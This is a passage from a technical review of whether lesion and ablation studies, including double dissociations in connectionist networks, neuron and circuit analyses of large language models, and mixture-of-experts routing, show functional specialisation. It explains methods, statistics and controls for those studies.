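David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) gives the best-known counterexample, a network that read words by way of their meaning. Connections from the letters first produced a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of clean-up connections then refined it. Removing 20% of the connections from the letters severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

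Both sets of connections processed both kinds of word. Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, so the clean-up loop helped concrete words more, and they depended less on the first step. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, describe this as a general pattern, in which one system handles two categories but each category depends more on a different part of it.

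Bullinaria and Chater (1995) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and on irregular ones. In small networks, damage could impair performance on either kind of item more than the other. In larger networks with widely distributed processing, these double dissociations disappeared, and damage consistently impaired performance on irregular items more.

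Bullinaria explains the difference by how much each hidden unit contributes to an output. In a network with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions were larger than the total, because contributions of the opposite sign cancelled them. Removing one unit could therefore reverse an answer, as if that unit were a small module. In a network with 100 hidden units, few contributions were that large. Bullinaria warns that avoiding such effects can take tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task needs.

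Regular items survived longer because the weight changes made in training for one regular item also help the others, while the changes for irregular items partly cancel. The outputs for regular items therefore end up further from the threshold for an error.

Plaut damaged two sets of connections, each of which contributed more to one of the two kinds of word. Bullinaria agrees that this can produce opposite deficits, and the disagreement is largely about whether to call the two sets modules. Their unequal contributions mean that they were specialised to a degree. Plaut's result therefore counts against inferring a separate module for each task, but not against inferring some difference in function.

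Word frequency explains another conflicting result, from a 1993 study by Virginia Marchman. She found that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones, but she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Bullinaria reproduced this result by making some irregular items 20 times as frequent as some regular ones.

Bullinaria found an exception to his own conclusion when he balanced frequency against regularity more carefully. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, the network lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular items under heavy damage. Removing hidden units and removing connections also affected the two kinds of item at different rates. He could therefore obtain a true cross-over in a fully distributed network by choosing the type and amount of damage. The single-resource argument does not rule this out, because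 the two types of damage do not reduce one common quantity.

McClelland and Lupyan got a larger cross-over in a single network that learned past tenses. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. When they hid the regular ending from it in 60% of cases during training, it learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions. The second deficit came from the training data, not from damage to any component, so comparing the two deficits gives little evidence about the network's parts.

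### Random variation between lesions

Even lesions of the same type and size can have different effects. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a network to form noun plurals and past tenses. They then damaged 1,065 copies of it by removing a random 3% of the connections from each. Scores on each kind of word roughly followed a skewed bell curve, and scores on different kinds were only partly correlated. Some copies therefore did much better on irregular nouns than on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett conclude that one should expect such pairs from the tails of the distribution.

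The small number of irregular nouns in the test probably adds to this variation. There were only 26, and the intact network got 20 right, so each one was worth 5% of the network's normal score on irregular nouns. Each of the more than 2,000 regular nouns was worth less than 0.05% of its normal score on regular nouns.

Plunkett and Bandelow ran a larger version in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology* (2006), with 13,720 lesions that each removed 1% of the connections. Davies reports the results under Plunkett and Bandelow's strictest definition, which required a damaged network to keep at least 95% of its normal performance on one kind of verb and at most 50% on the other. By this definition, 126 networks were impaired only on irregular verbs and one only on regular verbs. That one network forms a double dissociation with each of the 126, but publishing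 only the most striking pair would hide how much more often the damage impaired irregular verbs alone.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested the effects of both random variation and the location of the damage. Their network was simpler than Plaut's, with one set of connections from letters to meaning and another among the units for meaning. Random damage to the first set usually harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, but in some copies of the network the reverse was true, at every level of damage. Damage to the second set almost always harmed concrete words more.

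Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results as double dissociations within a single set of connections. This standard is lenient, because any copy with a larger error on one kind of word qualifies, however small the difference. The consistent deficit after damage to the second set is better evidence of a division of labour, and they interpret it that way.

### Shared machinery and misleading labels

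Two tasks can share nearly all their machinery and still show a large and reliable double dissociation if each needs one tiny part of its own. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. It would be wrong to conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

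Chater adds that tasks can dissociate because only one of them has a backup for the damaged part. Picking fruit and writing normally both use the right hand and the legs. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but may be unable to write with it, while a person with injured legs can write sitting down but may be unable to pick fruit. Self-repair that differs between tasks could have the same effect in a network.

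The tasks may also be the wrong categories. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulated 1970s processor, a machine that engineers already understand. The simulation reproduced all 3,510 of the processor's transistors, and they treated three video games as its behaviours. Removing single transistors gave misleading functional labels. A transistor may look specialised for one game if only that game fails without it, but the processor runs every game with the same basic operations.

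Solving and checking may also be categories of this kind. For example, ablating a component that recalculates single steps might harm checking more than solving on one set of problems. Someone who called the component a checker would then make wrong predictions about how ablating it affects other tasks that need recalculation.

### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that double dissociations don't prove that separate modules exist, but denies that neuropsychology needs such proof. Like the psychologist Max Coltheart, he argues that researchers infer the explanation that best fits all their evidence, as in other sciences. A double dissociation can support one explanation over the others without ruling them out.

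Bayes' theorem shows how much the evidence should count:

(odds of two routes after the evidence) = (odds before) × (probability of the evidence with two routes) / (probability of the evidence with one route)

Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's counts to estimate the last probability. If someone picks two of their lesions at random, the chance of getting one of each kind is

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

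If a network with two routes produced such a pair once in 10,000 draws, one double dissociation from two randomly chosen lesions would multiply the odds that the network has two routes by about 75. If someone had instead searched thousands of lesions for the pair, they would be likely to find one even in a network with one route, so finding it would be much weaker evidence for two.

Simulations also provide better alternatives to the two-route explanation. For KT and WB, one alternative began with a single network by Mark Seidenberg and Jay McClelland, which learned to pronounce over 97% of 2,897 regular and irregular words. It read made-up words less well than people do, but a later version largely corrected this. The full theory also has two routes, one through meaning, but its direct route learns both regular and irregular words, so neither route is needed only for irregular words. Coltheart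 and colleagues have a working computer model of the older theory, and the dispute is now about other evidence, such as whether patients who lose the meanings of words also misread irregular ones.

Testing a trained network avoids the assumption neuropsychologists must make that two patients had the same mental organisation before their injuries, because a researcher can make exact copies of one network and damage each copy differently.

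### Separate modifiability as a stricter rule

Sternberg's separate modifiability can also be used as a rule of inference. It requires one factor to change only part A and another to change only part B. This is easiest to test with a pure measure of each part, which reflects that part alone. Sternberg also takes a successful result as evidence that the two parts do different things.

The two factors in Sternberg's rule can be ablations, and the rule is then stricter than the one for a double dissociation. The first example of an ablation effect matrix shows a clear cross-over, but it satisfies Sternberg's rule only if its two small losses, of 3 and 4 points, are measurement error. Factors that do no damage, such as extra training, avoid the unnatural activity that ablation can cause.

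The inference is much weaker when there is only one measure for both parts. Suppose changing the format of a problem adds 100 milliseconds to a network's response time, a harder comparison adds 50, and both together add 150. Two separate stages would produce this result, but Henson points out that one module could also produce it by adding the two influences together. He considers selective effects on two measures much stronger evidence, provided one accepts that the missing effects are really zero. A non-significant result is not enough to establish that, so the researcher needs enough data to show that any remaining effect is negligible.

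### Controls for trained networks

The amount of damage needs to be comparable across components. Plaut removed a much larger share of the clean-up connections than of the connections from the letters. A better test is to remove 10%, 20%, 30% and so on from each component by the same method and compare the whole performance curves. If the components differ greatly in size or importance, researchers can also match lesions by their effect on a third task that should depend equally on both. A cross-over at every matched level is hard to explain with a single resource, but a cross-over that appears only at a particular pair of levels may be like Bullinaria's.

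Repeating each lesion shows how much of the difference is due to chance. An entire component can be removed in only one way, but a researcher can remove many random halves of it and report the full distribution of results, including how often each task shows the larger deficit, alongside the distribution for random control lesions. Each task also needs enough test items that a few errors cannot look like a selective loss.

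These repetitions don't show whether the division of labour depends on how training started. Testing that requires training several networks from different random seeds, which set their starting weights. Malharin and colleagues trained 10, made 10 copies of each, and damaged every copy at eight levels. Averaging results across seeds can hide specialisation, because the components may swap roles between networks. If A serves task 1 in five networks and task 2 in the other five, with interactions of +40 and −40 points, the average is zero even though every network specialised. Ignoring the signs would make even random differences look like specialisation. It is safer to use one set of test items to decide which component serves which task in each network, and a separate set to measure the interaction.

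Finally, the tasks should be equally difficult for the intact network. Malharin and colleagues damaged their networks only after the networks had learned concrete and abstract words about equally well. Equal accuracy is not enough if both scores are near 100%, because one task may still have much larger margins. A task can also be more robust because its items appear more often in the training data, as with Marchman's irregular verbs. One way to check that the tasks are matched is to shrink all the network's weights by the same factor, which Bullinaria uses as a smooth substitute for random damage. If this lowers performance on both tasks at the same rate, a selective loss after ablating one component is less likely to come from a difference in difficulty.

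## Specialisation in networks without built-in modules

Most neural networks have no designated solver or checker. They are trained on one loss, and any example can change any parameter. Several studies have nevertheless found parts of these networks that matter much more for some tasks than for others. Researchers have to search for these parts because nobody designated them in advance, and the search itself can make a part look specialised when it isn't.

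### Circular searches

If a search picks a component because removing it harms certain answers, that harm is weak evidence of specialisation. Removing the component also has to harm answers that the search didn't use, such as answers to new questions or to a different task of the same kind.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports an effect that did not recur. It describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a language model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Broca's aphasia makes speech fragmented and ungrammatical, while Wernicke's aphasia leaves it fluent but incoherent. A classifier, trained mainly on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, guided the search by scoring each damaged model's version of the Cinderella story or its instructions for making a sandwich. The search reached its target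 in 54 of 66 cases.

The lesions also damaged the models' answers to other prompts, but the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 such answers. When the two types of lesion were made in the same model for the same task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other, three times as many as expected by chance. The heads therefore seem to matter for language in general, and the intended type of aphasia appeared almost only in the one answer used to guide the search for heads.

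A second intervention in the same paper generalised better than the lesions. It took the average difference between a model's activity on patients' transcripts and on healthy speakers' transcripts, and added it to the model's activity. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions of the same models. This shows that adding a direction can make a model produce a style of speech, but not which part the intact model relies on for grammar or meaning.

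### Learned weight masks

An early method looks for the weights that a network needs for one sub-task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch with an adjustable probability of being on, initially 0.9.
3. Adjust these probabilities to do well on one sub-task, with a penalty that pushes them down.
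4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above one half.

The switches are either on or off because partial settings would rescale the weights and could give the network a new function. Csordás and colleagues used the resulting masks to test whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights whenever it needs the same function (reuse).

To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input selecting the operation. The masks for the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between. When only the addition weights were kept, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input selected multiplication. However, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which by itself limits how much the two masks could overlap.

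One test for reuse involved networks trained on two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. The same weights could have handled both additions. But in a recurrent network, removing the weights needed for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. Removing the weights needed for the second sum left accuracy at 99% on the first and 2% on the second.

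This is a clear double dissociation between two parts that do the same thing. The network had learned addition twice, and the copies differed only in which inputs and outputs they used. An ablation effect matrix that listed the two sums as separate tasks would look the same as a matrix for two different functions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult in ordinary networks because the weights that carry data to a shared part also transform the data.

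They found specialised weights in image classifiers as well. They trained one mask on all ten image classes and others on nine, so that the nine-class masks would remove weights needed only for the missing class. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and only slightly on the rest. Without the weights for aeroplanes, for example, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, whose images also tend to have blue backgrounds.

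Using a trained mask to test for specialisation is partly circular. A mask trained on addition should add well because the search optimised it for addition. Its failure at multiplication is also weak evidence, since the sparsity penalty removes weights that addition does not need. Choosing which of many weights to keep is itself a kind of training, and it might assemble a function that the intact network never used. Removing the selected weights and testing what remains is more informative, but it can separate two functions only if they share no essential weights.

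### Clusters of neurons

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided circularity by dividing networks into parts before testing what the parts did. They built a graph of neurons linked by connection strength or correlated activity, and split it into clusters with a standard algorithm. They then divided each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

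The drop in accuracy after ablating a group of neurons measured the group's importance. Several other measures captured coherence, meaning how far the group's neurons work on the same thing. One was the drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class minus the drop on the least-affected class, which measures selectivity. Another was how strongly a single artificial image could excite the whole group.

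They summarised each comparison in two ways. For the first, they ranked a group among its 19 controls and turned the rank into a number p, from 0.025 for the highest of the 20 to 0.975 for the lowest. With n groups,

Fisher statistic = −(1/n) × (sum of log p)

Groups no different from random ones would give about 0.98, and higher values mean that unusually many groups rank near the top. The other summary uses the size of the effect. With x for a group's score and μ for the average of its random controls,

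effect measure = average of 2x / (x + μ)

The effect measure is 1 if the groups do as much damage as their controls and higher if they do more. It can conflict with the Fisher statistic. Suppose two of four groups do 1.5 times as much damage as their controls on average and rank first, while the other two do none and rank last. The Fisher statistic is then about 1.86, which suggests specialisation, but the effect measure is only 0.6.

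This happened in a classifier of small photographs, with clusters based on connection strength across the whole network. The Fisher statistic for importance was 1.50, but the effect measure was 0.68, the value for a group that does about half as much damage as its controls. For the range of damage across classes, the Fisher statistic was 2.12 and the effect measure was 0.41. Hod and colleagues explain that the method can find some unusual groups even when the typical group is ordinary, and they count this as a positive result. The result supports a claim only about those groups, not about the network's clusters in general.

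The clusters were often unusually important, and single images often activated them strongly, but they rarely specialised in particular classes. In VGG-16, a larger image classifier, removing them did more damage than removing random groups (effect measures of 1.06 to 1.21), and the damage was more even across classes (0.79 to 0.88). The clusters may detect features that many classes share.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

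Han and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Original | Altered version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" (stand) | "The actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 (3) | 130 − 129 (1) |
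| Physical reasoning | 9 | A torch pointed at charcoal (absorbs) | A torch pointed at a steel blade (reflects) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) | Ali lost the competition (sad) |

To find the neurons that mattered for a task, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. A neuron's score is

(activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × (slope of the margin)

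The margin is how strongly the model prefers the original's answer to the altered version's answer, and the slope is how fast the margin rises with the neuron's activity. If the activity is 3 on the original and 1 on the altered version, and the slope is 0.2, the score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. Changing the neuron's activity from 3 to 1 on the original should lower the margin by about 0.4. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the change in the question and the answer depends on that response.

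Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of more than a million neurons. Attribution patching scores them all with two forward runs and one backward run per pair of questions, but it assumes the margin changes linearly with the neuron's activity. If the margin stays flat as the activity falls from 3 to 2 and then collapses, the slope at 3 is zero and the method misses the neuron.

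Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. For every pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, that means two tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains, so even tasks in the same domain had mostly different top neurons. But random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so the domains were far from independent.

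The ablations tested whether the overlap mattered. Each of the 2,070 combinations ablated neurons selected using one task and measured performance on another, which removes the most obvious circularity. The average loss was 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The same-domain average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of those combinations and had the largest drop. Weighting the four domains equally would reduce that average to 19.1 points.

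The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating its neurons lowered performance by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on non-social tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence is clearer for physical reasoning, where the corresponding losses were 16.0 and 4.1 points.

Selectivity also depended on how many neurons counted as important. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. In one model, ablating the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The specialisation is therefore concentrated in a few influential neurons.

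Han and colleagues suggest that using separate neurons for different computations keeps those computations from interfering with each other, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. They also point out that brains save energy by keeping most neurons inactive, whereas nothing in these models' loss penalises activity. Energy saving is therefore not necessary for specialisation. The study did not vary how the models were trained, so it does not test the interference explanation.

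### Controls for wording and topic

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary and formats. For example, physical questions mention objects and materials, while social questions mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to a topic could produce the same pattern as neurons involved in reasoning about it.

As one control, Han and colleagues applied the same procedure to GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but not the others. It got both versions of a question right in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on the non-language pairs because it tended to prefer the same answer to both versions.

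GPT-2 showed some grouping of neurons by domain, but much less than the large models, and most of it came from language. Without the language tasks, overlap within domains was 1.57 times that across domains, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The questions and the method alone therefore do not produce the full pattern. But the smallest of the other models has about two hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which may represent topics less richly, so this control cannot fully separate topic from reasoning.

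For the other control, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks directly by how similarly their questions were worded. They then scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the match expected by chance.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains |
| --- | --- |
| Overlap of important neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning, from a separate language model | 0.39 |
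| Average word meaning | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.12 |
| One tested model's own input vectors | 0.04 |

They also tested whether tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their wording would predict. The tasks did under all four measures of similarity, but the remaining effect was much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning (0.14) than after controlling for any of the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Wording may therefore explain part of the overlap, but apparently not all of it.

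None of these measures used the tested models' own representation of a whole question, which could capture topics better. Prompt format may also have had an influence. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Comparing these seven with the other two would show how much the template contributed.

### Replacement values from the same contrast

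Han and colleagues used the difference between the original and the altered question both to help rank the neurons and to test them, by replacing the neurons' activity with values from the altered question. If they had selected and tested the neurons on the same task, accuracy would almost certainly have dropped. Using different tasks for selection and testing avoids this, but the difference between the original and altered questions can be very similar across tasks in the same domain.

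For example, several language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural. A neuron that distinguishes the two will rank highly on one of these tasks. On another, replacing the neuron's value with its value from the altered question signals the opposite number, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. This shows that the tasks use the same signal, but it overstates how much worse the model would perform if the signal were merely missing.

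To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with zeros and with average values. The table gives the accuracy loss in points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Value from the altered question | Average value | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
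| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The losses were larger within domains than across them under every replacement, so the selectivity does not come only from inserting misleading values. But with average values, the losses within domains were only about an eighth to a third as large as with misleading values. Without information from its top physical-reasoning neurons, the model lost less than 2 points on other physical tasks. Either those neurons contribute little to performance on those tasks, or other neurons can compensate for them.

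Like any patching between two inputs, the search also misses neurons that respond the same way to both, such as one that detects only that a question is about arithmetic. The study therefore maps only the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, rather than everything a model needs for a domain.

### What the domain labels assume

The four domains are based on networks in the human brain. Han and colleagues assigned each task to the brain network they expected it to engage, but note that many of the tasks have not been tested in human brains. The labels are therefore hypotheses about people as well as about models.

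The label for formal reasoning is the least straightforward. It corresponds to the multiple demand network in the brain, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including memory tasks and puzzles. We might expect a close counterpart in a language model to matter for difficult physical and social questions too. Han and colleagues found neurons that were selective for arithmetic, logic and code, so these neurons may be more specialised than the brain network that inspired the label.

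The clustering procedure had to produce four groups, and the significance test compared the chosen labels with random ones, so the statistics do not show that these four domains are the best way to divide the tasks. A finer division, such as one that separates code from arithmetic, might fit better.

The same issue arises for language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence, such as grammar and word forms, from functional competence, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. It defines formal competence by the computations in the human language network. A model could be well organised for producing language without separating the two competences in this way.

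### The language-network localiser

Neuroscientists find the language network with a localiser, which compares brain activity under two conditions that differ mainly in the ability being studied. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to language models. They selected the units whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of made-up words. When they set these units to zero, performance on language tasks fell markedly. Their results for reasoning were mixed.

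A localiser selects units without measuring performance, so the selection does not guarantee a later drop in accuracy. But a difference in activity between conditions does not show that the model uses that difference. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also object that zeroing the selected units might harm language performance because it removes neurons with unusually large activity, rather than a language network. Some neurons have activity up to 20 times as large as others in their layer. These neurons are likely to show large differences between conditions, and disturbing them can severely impair the model. Zeroing random units with equally large activity would test this explanation.

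Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, extended the method to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To localise units for social reasoning, they compared responses to stories about a person's false belief with responses to stories about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared responses to hard and easy sums. They then zeroed the 1% of units with the strongest response, the 1% with the weakest, or random units.

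Removing the strongest units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the weakest units did more harm. Removing the units from the mathematics localiser also damaged social reasoning more than removing the units from the social localiser, the opposite of what selectivity requires.

These results do not rule out specialised parts for reasoning. Jamaa and colleagues suggest their localisers may have been too narrow, since the one for mathematics used only addition and subtraction. Han and colleagues used a score that also includes each neuron's effect on the answer, and found neurons selective for formal and physical reasoning. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against selecting neurons by activity alone than against specialisation.

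### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for whole circuits in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of objects in boxes. "Formal" here refers to the form of language, so arithmetic counts as functional.

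They scored the connections between attention heads and layers with a refined version of attribution patching, which averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. They then kept the highest-scoring connections and gave all others their values from an altered input. The share of performance that a circuit recovers is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything altered) / (intact model's score − score with everything altered)

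If the intact model scores 10 and the fully altered one scores −10, a circuit that scores 7 has a faithfulness of 17/20, or 85%. Each circuit had to reach this level. To compare two tasks, Hanna and colleagues measured how much the two tasks' circuits overlapped and ran each circuit on the other task. The table gives medians.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap of connections | Faithfulness on the other task |
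| --- | --- | --- |
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Two formal tasks shared only slightly more connections than a formal and a functional task did, so overlap showed little sign of a single network for language. Faithfulness separated formal and functional tasks more clearly, and an algorithm that grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks together. The separation was even stronger when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or single neurons.

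They consider faithfulness the more meaningful measure because it gives more weight to influential connections, whereas overlap counts all connections equally. But faithfulness between tasks in the same category was also low. A circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. This suggests that formal tasks use related mechanisms rather than one component that performs them all.

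They also asked whether functional tasks appeared to overlap with formal ones only because the questions were in words. Two functional tasks without ordinary language, arithmetic and copying random word fragments, overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, almost as much as the other functional tasks did. Much of the overlap between circuits came instead from the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Every circuit used all of these layers. Removing the connections common to all circuits at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

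### Units, thresholds and tasks

Han and colleagues found substantial sharing among language tasks, while Hanna and colleagues, using a similar measure of overlap, found little. The results are compatible because the studies counted different things.

| Study | Unit | How the unit qualifies | Amount selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | Neuron inside a feed-forward layer | High positive attribution score | 0.1% of neurons |
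| Hanna and colleagues, main analysis | Connection between attention heads and layers | High attribution score, positive or negative | Enough for 85% faithfulness |
| Jamaa and colleagues | One number in the output of a block of layers | Large response to the localiser | 1% of units |

The choice of unit can hide or reveal specialisation. If two tasks use different neurons in the same feed-forward layer, Han and colleagues count the tasks as separate. The main analysis by Hanna and colleagues treats the whole layer as one unit, so both tasks count as using it. Their single-neuron analysis is not directly comparable with Han and colleagues' either, because it scored components' output values rather than the neurons inside the feed-forward layers.

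Thresholds matter for a similar reason. A set of the most influential neurons can leave out general machinery, but a circuit has to include enough of it to perform the task alone. The circuits made of connections covered between 0.7% and 3% of a model on average, and the circuits made of whole components covered about 25%. Han and colleagues' results became less selective as they included more neurons, so larger sets will probably look less specialised. Unequal sizes also limit overlap. If one circuit has 0.7% of a model's connections and another has 3%, their overlap cannot exceed about 0.24, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

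The two studies also used different tasks. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks. So 10 of the 28 pairs of language tasks in the first study could share neurons simply because both tasks involve number, compared with only 1 of the 10 pairs of formal tasks in the second. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this kind of sharing. High overlap among such tasks is good evidence of neurons for grammatical agreement, but weaker evidence of a component for language as a whole.

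## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models have built-in parts called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Training usually determines both what each expert does and how the router chooses. The router's choices are easy to record, so researchers often describe an expert by the inputs it receives. Studies from 2026 disagree about what experts do, partly because they treat different kinds of evidence as proof of a function.

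### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary language model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller ones, the experts. The idea comes from the 1991 mixture of local experts, but modern models choose experts separately in each layer and for each token. For a token with activations x, the layer works as follows:

1. The router gives every expert a score and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ that sum to 1.
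2. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token.
3. The layer adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x), weighted by the probabilities:

y = sum over the k chosen experts of pᵢEᵢ(x)

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output y is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x), and the other two experts do nothing for this token. The model then adds y to the residual stream, which is the running total of all earlier layers' outputs. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token.

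A router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts, as the 1991 gate did. Trainers discourage this with a load-balancing loss, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write as

balancing loss = n × (sum over all experts of fᵢPᵢ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average probability. With four experts and one choice per token, even use gives a loss of 1, and sending every token to one expert with probability 1 gives a loss of 4. The slope of the loss with respect to Pᵢ is nfᵢ, so training puts the most downward pressure on the probabilities of the busiest experts.

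This loss can work against specialisation, depending on which texts it is computed over. Suppose a mathematics document uses experts 1 and 2 equally, and a French document uses experts 3 and 4 equally. Over both documents together, the loss is 1, the same as for even use. But over either document alone, it is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2, so training pushes the model to spread each document across all four experts. Developers often compute the loss over only a few documents at a time because this requires less communication between machines.

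### Chosen, different or needed

Statements that an expert specialises in something can mean three things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | Measurement |
| --- | --- |
| The router chooses the expert more often for some inputs | Routing counts or weights for each kind of input |
| The expert computes something different from the others | Outputs of several experts on the same input, or the words that each expert's output makes more likely |
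| The model needs the expert for those inputs | Ablation, tested on those inputs and on others, with random experts as a control |

Routing counts can show perfect specialisation even when experts compute the same function. For example, a router could send French to one expert and German to another even if the two had identical parameters, and swapping them would then change nothing. Even when experts compute different things, the model may not need any particular one, because others may compensate.

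Routing counts can look specialised when the router has learned nothing. Suppose a fixed rule assigns each word in the vocabulary to a random expert. The expert that happens to get the digits will process much more of a mathematics text than of a novel. Training a model with this rule would show how much of the difference in a learned router's counts between domains comes from vocabulary alone. If the rule instead picked a new random expert each time a token appeared, all experts would train on the same mix of text, and any differences between them would be due to chance.

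Routing statistics also poorly predict how much damage removing an expert will do. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete, such as how often the router chooses an expert. At 200 token positions per test, they ranked the active experts by one of these statistics and compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked expert with the damage from removing the lowest-ranked one. None of the 60 tests, which covered five layers in each of three models, found a reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. The router's weight for the specific token did predict the damage, but only in the last layer of one model, OLMoE.

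Redundancy helps to explain this. Engmann and colleagues removed several experts at once in the last layer of OLMoE and in five earlier layers. In the earlier layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. This raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss and a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by under 9%. In the last layer, removing only two experts raised the loss by 0.155. These experiments removed experts at one position in one layer, so they could miss damage that builds up when an expert is absent throughout a text.

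### Committees, tasks and single experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the same few experts dominate in every domain. They grouped the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, into nine domains such as physics and law, and recorded the routing probabilities in three models. They then took the experts ranked in the top k in more than 80% of domains, and kept those with the best combinations of high and stable rank. In the layers they present as representative, these "standing committees" had two to five members and received 30% to 70% of the routing weight. On average, the sets of top experts for two domains had an overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical sets.

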